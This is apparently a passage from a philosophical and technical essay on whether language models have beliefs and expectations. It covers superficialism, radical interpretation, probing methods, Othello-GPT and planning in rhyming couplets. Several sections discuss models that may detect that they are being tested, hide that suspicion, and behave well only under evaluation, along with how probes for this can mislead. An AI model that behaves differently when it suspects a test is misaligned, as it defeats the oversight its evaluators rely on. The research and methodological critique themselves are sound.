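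Another of his examples is closer to an expectation. A program that looks for faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it takes for granted that the power supply works, but it has not stored a statement saying so. The information is implicit in its having reached this step. A language model might presume things in a similar way. Suppose training had given it a fixed habit of writing as if every user were an adult. There might be no activation that meant "this user is an adult", and a probe could not learn to detect one, because a probe needs examples in which the state differs.

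A representation can also be present without the corresponding belief. The computer that runs the chess program may have the program's text on its disk, including the instruction about the queen. But as Cummins points out, the underlying software reads this text, and the chess program has no access to it. In a milder example, some models in Ma and Rui's experiment carried the coming rhyme at the line break but took it from elsewhere. A search for inner representations can therefore miss an expectation that shows in behaviour, or find a representation of something the model doesn't expect.

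### Schwitzgebel's superficialism

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends superficialism, the view that whether someone believes something depends only on fairly observable, "superficial" facts about them. He also classes Davidson and Dennett as superficialists. In his main example, people who believe that plaid dungarees are hideous tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. On a purely behavioural version of the view, even an object made of solid balsa wood would have the belief if it always acted and reacted as such people do. Such an object is physically impossible, but the example shows how little the view requires of a believer's internal structure. Conversely, a creature with a brain like ours but none of these tendencies would not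 have the belief.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain causes them to be outgoing, but they count as an extravert because of their pattern of acting, feeling and thinking. His own version of superficialism counts conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise, as part of the surface. It also counts the tendency to enter further cognitive states, such as drawing a conclusion, if we can ultimately explain those states in terms of behaviour and experience. It excludes brain states and the details of how a system processes information.

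He doubts that we will soon agree on whether any AI system is conscious, so he introduces "belief*", which is belief that doesn't require consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when it is relevant, rarely denies it and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. In March 2025, he found that the models of the time met these conditions for widely known facts, such as the capital of France, but not in general. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, then counted the places in the same answer and arrived at cobalt.

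One condition for belief* allows for expectations that a model doesn't mention. If what the model believes* implies something that matters for the text it is about to write, it should either write that or enter a state that makes it easier to write later. The "rabbit" state at the line break could be such a state. But a model that behaved as if it suspected a test, and denied this when asked, would meet some conditions and fail others. Schwitzgebel treats mixed patterns as in-between cases (a later section discusses such conflicts).

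Schwitzgebel's account implies that a state which could never affect any output makes no difference to what a model believes*, however accurately a probe can read it. For belief in the full sense, the state might still matter if it affected conscious experience. Schwitzgebel thinks we can comfortably say that a paralysed person believes something, because the paralysis excuses the lack of behaviour. He thinks our intuitions don't settle whether someone believes something if they feel passionately sure of it but, for no reason, have no inclination to say it or act on it. An isolated state in a network is more like the second case, except that nobody has shown that it comes with any feeling.

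### How a state can affect output

A state in a network could have no effect on any possible output. Suppose a simple network's last layer receives two numbers and uses only the first, so that (3, 5) and (3, 9) give the same output. If the second number is high in tests and low in ordinary conversations, a probe could use it to tell the two apart almost perfectly, but no question or task could make it affect the output. Representationalists would usually agree with superficialists that this network does not expect a test, because the second number plays no role in its processing.

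A superficialist, who attributes expectations on the basis of behaviour, must consider every possible output. Suppose a model suspects a test while it answers a harmless question, and would have given the same answer anyway. If the suspicion would have made it refuse a more tempting request, it affects the model's possible behaviour, and a superficialist can count it. Experimenters can try only some of the possible prompts, so they can't be sure that a state never has an effect without tracing the network's connections.

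A state can also affect the output without the model mentioning it. Someone who takes an umbrella to work shows that they expect rain, even if they don't say so. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared for "rabbit" by writing about hunger. Representationalists, interpretationists and superficialists can all accept this kind of expectation.

Behaviour alone can sometimes reveal an expectation that a model has not stated. Wilder, who studies how language models make decisions, describes a test that assumes a belief should sum up everything an agent knows about an uncertain fact. Once we know the belief, the agent's actions should give us no further information about the fact, so P(action | belief, fact) = P(action | belief). Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. If the 30% reflects everything the model knows about who is ill, it should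 order scans at the same rate for ill and healthy patients. If it orders them for 24 of the 30 who are ill (80%) and 28 of the 70 who are healthy (40%), its choices reflect information that its reported probabilities leave out.

This would not prove that the model had a hidden estimate of the disease. It might order more scans for older patients as a matter of policy, and they might be ill more often. According to Wilder, strong language models come close to passing the test in simple decision tasks.

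The hardest states to classify are those that affect the output only when a researcher intervenes. Suppose a state normally takes values between 0 and 5, and the next layer responds only to the amount by which the state exceeds 10. The state then has no effect in ordinary use. If a researcher multiplies a value of 5 by four, the next layer receives 20 and responds with a strength of 10, and the model might start writing about tests. This shows only that the network could use the state. A superficialist has little reason to count the effect, because the tendencies that make up a belief are tendencies under roughly normal conditions, and changing an activation directly is more like brain surgery than asking a question.

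Removing a state, as Ghosh did with the truth directions, is a better test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. But even if the model's answers stay the same, the state may ordinarily be used, because another part of the network may have compensated for its removal.

An intervention might also remove an obstacle to expressing an expectation. Suppose training had taught a model to suppress every sign that it suspected a test, and a researcher disabled the suppression. Disabling it would be like curing someone's paralysis, and superficialists could use Schwitzgebel's idea of an excuse to argue that the model had the suspicion before. To check whether the intervention revealed the suspicion or created it, the researcher could also apply it to ordinary conversations. If the model then spoke of tests in those conversations, the intervention probably created the suspicion.

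### Radical interpretation

Davidson gave the name "radical interpretation" to the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it in advance. His interpreter can use only behaviour. Chalmers contrasts this with David Lewis's 1974 version, in which the interpreter knows every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system. Lewis asks how to get from these facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. With a language model, Davidson's interpreter could read transcripts and hold conversations, while Lewis's could also use the weights, activations and training history.

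Knowing the weights gives Lewis's interpreter all of Davidson's evidence as well, because the weights determine how the model would respond to any prompt, apart from randomness in choosing each token. But the extra facts do not make Lewis a representationalist of Fodor's kind. His interpreter still has to find beliefs and desires that make sense of Karl, the person being interpreted, and need not find a separate inner sentence for each of them.

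In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis decided that he should have asked about Karl as a member of a kind, not about Karl alone. This matters for states that have no effect on a particular occasion. Lewis argued elsewhere that a madman could be in pain even if his pain made him think about mathematics and never made him groan, because he would be in the state that makes most people groan. By similar reasoning, a state that usually makes a model more cautious could be a suspicion even in a conversation where it changes nothing.

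It is less clear what a model's "kind" would be. Other conversations with the same model are an obvious choice, since the weights are the same and a researcher can look for the same state in each. It may be hard to match states between different models, even ones from the same developer.

### When several interpretations fit

Wilder points out that we can make sense of any behaviour if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences. Interpreters therefore have to assume some standard of what a rational agent would think and do. But two ordinary interpretations can also fit the same behaviour equally well.

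Suppose a shop assistant would like to close ten minutes early, which is worth 2 points to him, but an inspector might come. On one interpretation, he puts the chance of an inspection at 30% and counts being caught as a loss of 10 points. On another, he puts the chance at 15% and counts being caught as a loss of 20 points. Both give an expected loss of 3 points (0.3 × 10 or 0.15 × 20), which is more than the 2 points he would gain, so he stays open in both cases. He stays open whenever the chance of an inspection times the loss from being caught is greater than his gain from closing early. Halving the chance and doubling the loss leaves that product the same, so it never changes his choice.

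Suppose a stranger with a clipboard appears outside, and the assistant becomes twice as careful. On the first interpretation, his estimate of the chance of an inspection has risen from 30% to 60%, and on the second from 15% to 30%. Both interpretations still fit his behaviour, but the first implies that he took the clipboard as stronger evidence. By Bayes' rule, the first change is correct if a clipboard is 3.5 times as likely when there is an inspection as when there isn't, and the second if it is about 2.4 times as likely. An interpreter who knew the true figure could choose between them by assuming that the assistant weighed evidence correctly, but his behaviour alone does not establish that he did.

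Quine and Davidson argued for a broader conclusion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining what people mean and believe. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this to Chalmers's proposal for thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy all the constraints equally well, researchers have no single correct log to recover, and what they write down will depend on choices they have already made. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find stricter constraints and justify them.

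Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. If two interpretations of a model agree about everything it would ever do, a developer can use either to predict its behaviour. But the two may still disagree about whether the model suspects a test, which leaves a developer who wants to know that without an answer.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig objects that we also apply words like "believe" to ourselves, without first studying our own behaviour. The shop assistant presumably knows whether he thinks an inspection is likely, so one of the two interpretations may be right even if his behaviour fits both. This helps less with language models, whose reports about themselves can be unreliable. Lewis's wider evidence could help more. If a network computed the chance of an inspection separately from the cost of being caught, an experimenter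 could change one and see what the network did. But if training had given it a single measure of how careful to be, nothing inside it would favour either interpretation.

### Should researchers start from behaviour?

Friedman and Duede base their case for starting from behaviour partly on a 2017 article in which Krakauer and colleagues argued that neuroscientists can't understand the brain by studying its circuits in isolation.

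Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two meet, they adjust their signals to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. But when they watched fish catching prey, they realised that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce much more local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that their earlier experiments would never have revealed. A probe trained only on artificial test scenarios could mislead researchers in a similar way.

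For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. Researchers can vary the training or standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. Friedman and Duede also want "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. An obvious invitation to commit fraud is not a severe test of whether a model suspects an evaluation, because a well-behaved model would turn it down even if it suspected nothing.

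Friedman and Duede give the example of a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as whether to pick disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can describe this result without saying that the models believe anything. The result is therefore useful to developers whether or not models have beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether a model has an expectation. Their main claim is about how to do research, and they accept that work on models' internals is still worth pursuing.

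Goldstein and Levinstein argue that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to what happens inside them, so representationalists are in a better position than interpretationists to find out whether models have beliefs. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently. One response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is to explain the varied behaviour by a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, in which case what a model says may differ from what it believes. Friedman and Duede reply that perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what a model wants.

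Behavioural evidence about models is richer than this exchange suggests. Researchers can restart a model from exactly the same point thousands of times and change one word each time, which nobody can do with a person. Agents that work on software for hours also now produce long records of planned action. Internal access is complete only in the sense that someone with the weights can read every number. Outside researchers often can't get the weights of the strongest models, and even the developers don't know what most of the numbers stand for.

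A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a special problem for anyone who starts from behaviour, because every experiment on a model's behaviour is a test. If a model behaves well in all of them, it may behave well in general, or it may have recognised each one as a test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may change their behaviour when they detect observation, but leave open how to design experiments that allow for this. Researchers with internal access can keep the prompt the same, remove the state that seems to mark it as a test, and see whether the model behaves worse. That would still be evidence from behaviour, so interpretationists could use it too.

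## What does it show that an expectation can be decoded from a network?

To remove a state that seems to mark a prompt as a test, researchers first have to find it among the thousands of numbers in an activation. They often start with a linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of those numbers.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations at a line break carry information about how the next line will end. To keep things simple, she asks only whether it will end with an animal. She would go through these steps:

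1. Run the model on 2,000 opening lines and save the activation h at each line break.
2. Let the model finish each couplet, and label the activation 1 if the second line ends with an animal and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Set 400 of the activations aside with their labels.
4. On the other 1,600, fit a weight for each entry of the activation (together called w) and a single number b, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) comes as close as possible to the labels.
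5. Use w and b to predict the 400 labels that she set aside.

To compute w·h, each entry of h is multiplied by its weight in w and the results are added. The logistic function then turns the sum of w·h and b into a probability, p. If an activation had only two entries, h = (2, 1), and the fitted values were w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the total would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. The model's own weights stay the same throughout.

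Each activation in the model that Rubin and colleagues used has 5,120 entries, so a probe has enough weights that it could fit 1,600 training labels perfectly even if the labels were random. Only its success on new examples is therefore evidence that the activations carry the information.

A probe's success also shows that the information is easy to read, since a single weighted sum is enough. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can follow any clues that a child can. Similarly, if a small probe can extract something, the much larger network could too. But a child might fail where an adult would succeed, so a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

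The network may still not use information available to it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that even linear functions are powerful when activations have many entries. Some linear function may well pick out a simple fact about the world that later layers never use.

### Comparing real labels with random ones

A probe can also do well by memorising. If it has to identify parts of speech and the same words appear in the training and test data, it could learn to recognise each word and remember the answer, even if the activations held no information about grammar. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training a second probe on a "control task", in which each word gets a fixed random label, so only memorising can solve it. The difference between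 the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, a selectivity of 5 points. This probe can memorise almost any labels, so it may have memorised the real ones. Another scores 90% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones, a selectivity of 35 points. The second probe is less accurate but gives better evidence that the activations carry the property in an easily readable form. In part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small multi-layer networks of similar accuracy.

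*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The control score might therefore reflect how hard it is to memorise the labels for a particular vocabulary, so selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone.

The method is still in use. Random labels help rule out memorising, but the probe may still have picked up some other property that tends to accompany the right one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

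Researchers can design a control to test a particular alternative explanation for a probe's success. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when researchers patched them into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

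### Truth probes and the word "not"

An early failure shows how much an unnoticed property can matter. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model. The probes were small multi-layer networks rather than linear probes, and were trained on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They were 81–83% accurate on statements about scientific facts, which were not in their training data.

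Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated facts fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy rose only to 53–60%.

A probe that classified 82% of the original statements correctly but ignored "not" would classify only 18% of their negations correctly. The actual scores were between 18% and 50%, which suggests the probes may have relied partly on something like whether the words in a statement belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together in both the true sentence and the false one.

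Yetman replies that such probes still find information correlated with truth, and that even an indirect correlation can be useful. For example, cells in the early visual cortex respond to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses their activity as information about objects. This is a good defence of the claim that the network's activations carry information, but it doesn't support the claim that they mark statements as true, as a belief would require.

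Herrmann and Levinstein report that the failure with negation led computer scientists such as Marks and Tegmark to look for directions that remain coherent when statements are negated or combined. Training on equal numbers of statements and negations also helps, because a feature that is unaffected by "not" can then score only 50%. By 2026, Mendozza and Søgaard had reported truth directions that worked across subjects when the training data was diverse, though the directions were only moderately coherent.

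However, each such fix rules out only one alternative explanation. The probe for animals at the end of a line might respond to first lines that mention carrots, whatever the model is about to write. To rule that out, the researcher would need couplets that mention carrots in the first line but don't end with an animal.

### When the prompt determines the direction

Probes for evaluation awareness have a similar problem. Researchers often build them by averaging a model's activations over prompts that announce a test, then subtracting the average over prompts that resemble ordinary use. They score the resulting direction in activation space by how well it separates tests from real requests in other prompts, and some have compared these scores to find out whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

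In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026), Noël examined how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts. He wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six to present ordinary use, and put the same task text inside each. He then scored the direction from each of the 36 pairings on 400 other prompts. The main comparison used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

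Noël paired one announcement of a test with three versions of ordinary use. The correlation between a model's score and its size was +0.94 with one version, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with the third. Across all 36 pairings, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether scores rise or fall with size, and Noël's design could produce either result.

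A correlation across four models could easily be due to chance. But the trend for each wording was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the 400 prompts, and two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Much of the rest arose because the models' ranking changed with the wording, so more test prompts would hardly help. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as earlier studies suggested.

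The directions also differed by wording. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles. Directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The prompts used for scoring were also flawed, because the "tests" were artificial multiple-choice questions and the rest were real requests. A program that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993, since words like "choice" were typical of the tests and words like "write" were typical of the requests. Noël also applied the method of one of the earlier studies after randomly swapping the labels within its pairs of prompts. The resulting directions were meaningless, but they still reached 70–116% of the published scores.

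Noël says that his result concerns the measurement and doesn't settle whether models represent being tested. But it does affect what content we can attribute to a direction. Suppose a researcher labels one direction "this is a test", and an equally reasonable choice of wording gives another direction that classifies the same conversation as ordinary use. The model's activation is the same in both cases and the difference comes from the researcher's wording, so neither classification alone is enough to establish what the activation represents.

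The network may still have a stable state that represents "this is a test". About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, and averaging over many wordings should make that shared part clearer. It would be the best candidate for such a state, but it might also represent something else that all the announcements share, such as a formal tone, so the researcher would need to vary that as well.

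### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether a network uses the information a probe can decode from it involves Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues presented in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

In the board game Othello, one player places black discs and the other places white. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model had to predict the next move from a list of the previous ones, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

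After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible first moves.

The position on the board is a useful test case because the model never outputs it, yet it determines which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, but two-layer probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the two-layer probes had an error rate of about 26%.

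In the intervention, Li and colleagues changed one square by adjusting the activations until the probe read, for example, a white disc as black. They then let the model predict its next move. If the model relied on the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach.

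### Black or white, mine or yours?

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move rather than by its colour. Accuracy rose from about 75% for "black" and "white" to as much as 99.6% for "mine" and "yours".

The reason is that the players take turns. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when s × t = +1. An activation could carry both s and t, but a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them, which cannot give their product. A two-layer probe can compute the product. The two-layer probes had therefore themselves converted the model's "mine" and "yours" into the researchers'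 "black" and "white".

This scheme suits the game because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own, so the model doesn't need to track colours. The result doesn't seem peculiar to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy and very similar features.

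The original intervention could not have revealed the mistake. On any one turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it either from mine to yours or from yours to mine, so the edit works whichever description is right. Researchers can distinguish the two descriptions only by using one direction on both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues added a single "mine" direction to the activations, which turns a disc black on Black's turns and white on White's. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

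Researchers can make the same mistake with expectations. Suppose a network sorts conversations by whether somebody will grade the answer. A probe for "this is a test of an AI system" might score well because most such tests are graded, and adding the probe's direction might change the model's behaviour in the expected way. But the same state would also be active when a student asks for help with graded homework. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to think of the alternative description and look for conversations that fit only one of the two.

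### What interventions leave open

Changing a state can affect the output even when the network normally reaches its answer another way. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer where the model's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and more often so towards the end. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The model could therefore use the board in those positions, but may often have predicted moves without it.

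An edit can also create a state that the network would never enter by itself. Othello-GPT seemed to undo some of these edits. In an example that Li and colleagues show, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour, and the change lasted only because they repeated it in later layers. In a more extreme experiment in 2024, Anthropic held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its maximum normal value. Yetman recounts that Claude then described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes about itself, but not that Claude ever takes itself for a bridge in ordinary use.

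Swapping in activations from another real input, as Ma and Rui did with poems, avoids some of this difficulty. Geiger and colleagues distinguish such swaps from edits that can set a state to any value. A swap uses only values that the network produces on real inputs, but placing a state from one poem among the activations from another may still create a combination that never occurs naturally.

One activation can also carry several kinds of information, so an edit aimed at one may change another. Yetman recommends Harding's check of running probes for other properties before and after the edit to see whether their predictions change. If removing a "test" state also changes the output of a probe for fiction, the researcher can't tell which change affected the model's behaviour.

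### How flexible may the mapping be?

A more general problem is that the mapping between a network's activations and the researcher's hypothesis can be too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs, so that interventions on the network have exactly the effects the algorithm predicts.

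One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so each activation identifies its input. An unrestricted mapping can therefore act as a lookup table, assigning each activation the value that the hypothesis gives for its input. The mapping can contain all the reasoning needed to get that value, so the network need not have done any of it.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They trained flexible mappings between language models and an algorithm for choosing the right name. The mappings predicted the effects of interventions perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Simpler mappings were enough in trained models, and the longer a model had been trained, the simpler the mapping could be. We therefore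 learn more about a network from how simple a mapping can be than from whether one exists.

Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable in a form that a linear mapping can't capture. But researchers who allowed only linear mappings would never find one. Geiger and colleagues suggest testing whether a mapping works on new kinds of input, instead of requiring it to be linear. A mapping that identifies a "same or different" state using shapes and faces should also predict what the network does with arrows. A mapping that only listed the states for particular shapes and faces would fail, because it would have no entries for arrows.

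### What counts as a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg limit the mapping in their definition of a "world model". In this definition, α turns the state of the world, W, into the network's input, and f turns that input into an activation. The network contains a world model if g(f(α(W))) = φ(W) for some functions g and φ. Both must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher has chosen in advance, which rules out codebooks. In Othello, W is the game, α lists the moves, f is the first part of the network, g is the linear probe, and φ gives the owner of each disc.

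They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function could read the same thing directly from the input. Othello-GPT's record of who owns each disc seems to pass this test, but its record of which squares are empty doesn't, because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when its name is missing from the list of moves. A world model is "emergent" if no such function could read it from the output either, and "causal" if it helps determine some aspect of the output.

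Noël's result about word counts matters here. If a program can tell tests from real requests by counting words, a probe that also tells those prompts apart has not found anything learned in this sense. The model may still represent being tested, but showing that would require tests and real requests with nearly the same vocabulary.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems will have at most "local" world models, which work for some kinds of input and not for others. A state might reliably indicate which programming tasks are tests but mean nothing in conversations about health. Such a state could have definite content in programming tasks, but a probe trained on those tasks would give no reason to think the model suspects a test anywhere else.

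Their definition also covers only representations of how things are, whereas an expectation concerns what comes next. The sound at the end of a couplet's first line is already in the input and largely determines the coming rhyme. A probe at the line break could therefore predict the rhyme by detecting that sound, even if the model had not yet selected a word.

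## Do language models anticipate text they have not yet written?

Probes can predict other features of a text besides its rhymes. Before a language model writes the first word of a reply, its activations carry information about how long the reply will be, which animal will appear in a story and whether an answer will be correct. The information could be there because the model has already worked out what to write, or for another reason.

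### Predicting a reply from the prompt

Dong and colleagues trained small two-layer probes to predict six features of a model's whole reply from the activations that the model uses to compute the first token. Four of the features were the number of tokens in the reply, the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem, the animal that a story introduces, and the option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasons. The other two were whether the model would answer a hard exam question correctly and whether it would take the right side on a factual claim. The researchers chose features that could not be inferred from the first token alone.

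The study tested four models with seven or eight billion weights. The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in the versions trained further for conversation, and less strongly in the versions trained only to predict text. For the other features, the baseline was random guessing, which is right 25% of the time for four animals, 20% for five options and 50% for the two yes-or-no features. The probes did clearly better than this baseline, and still beat it on data sets they had not seen in training.

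Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, repeated the animal test. On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, their probe had an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 combines how many of a probe's picks are right with how many cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.)

Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If a story opens with a pond, a probe that merely detected the pond would do better than chance by picking a frog over a camel. A harder baseline would be a predictor given only the words of the prompt. Dong and colleagues argue that the probes found more than simple correlations, because some features became readable only after several layers of processing. But when Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment, the probe for animals did well from the second layer onward. A model could have encoded the pond by then, but that is early for it to have chosen a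 character.

The rival explanation is that the state helps the model choose its present token and only incidentally predicts later ones. A model about to begin a bedtime story needs to encode the genre, because that makes "Once" a good first word. The same information predicts a short reply that mentions a rabbit, even if the network does not yet represent a rabbit. Hanna and Ameisen give the more extreme example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, even though the model has nothing to plan.

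They also tested whether the choice of animal depended on the state that the probe had read. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at the end of the first prompt, in every layer, with those from the second. In every model, the second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal usually remained. The swap did not change the story's opening sentence, so the model could still have used information stored there. But the text before the animal also showed little sign of preparation, since "a small, curious" could introduce a squirrel as easily as a fox.

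### What counts as planning?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a definition of planning that tries to exclude such cases. They break activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. A model is planning a future token if some earlier feature meets two conditions:

1. **It encodes the future token.** The last step of a language model turns an activation into a score for every token. Applied to the feature alone, this step must put the future token near the top of the list.
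2. **It influences the tokens before it.** The researchers subtract the feature at the earlier position and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the future token must change, and the future token must disappear from the text.

In the counting example, a feature that promoted "8" while the model was writing "4" would fail unless removing it also changed the "4" and the "6". Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation if a feature encodes the future token but has an effect only immediately before that token. They give no verdict if the token was already in the prompt or if the edit produces nonsense.

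Given the line about the carrot, Google's small model Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any point in the line, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model had apparently improvised the rhyme.

On 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, the same model planned some tokens and improvised others. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come several tokens later. Without the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the program failed its tests. The version of Gemma without instruction training also planned, but it made more mistakes on these cases. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines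 planning rather than creating it.

Another of their examples shows a weakness in the definition. The model was writing a formula that contained the factor (n + 2). The earliest feature that counted as planning the "2" was more than 150 tokens earlier, at the word "find" in the task description. It was in the network's first layer, which has hardly begun to combine information from different words. Removing the feature made the model try a different, incorrect method. The edit seems at least as likely to have changed how the model read the task as to have deleted a plan to write "2".

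The definition also omits a condition that Hanna and Ameisen set, which is that the state must cause the model to write both the planned word and a context in which that word fits. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already have a state for "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that state may stop it from writing "Austin" later. They don't count this as planning, because the model would write "is" in any case.

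An internal state that represents later text could still be an expectation even if it doesn't affect the words the model chooses before it. People often foresee how a sentence will end without choosing any of their words for that reason. A test for planning can therefore miss the states that are most purely predictive.

### The couplet experiment and its repetition

In the 2025 experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit" at the end of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features, which then promoted the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are usually active before a comparison. The researchers had guessed that the model would improvise instead.

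When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "a powerful habit" instead and left out the comparison. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" there and added a feature for "green" from another poem, "green" became a likely ending although it doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at the other tokens they tried. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, for instance, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

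The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. *What's the plan?* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model is closed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment at Anthropic on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, using the tool that turns an activation into a readable description and the description back into an activation. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit and the word "habit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. When they added the difference between these two activations to the model's activation at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious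 mouse".

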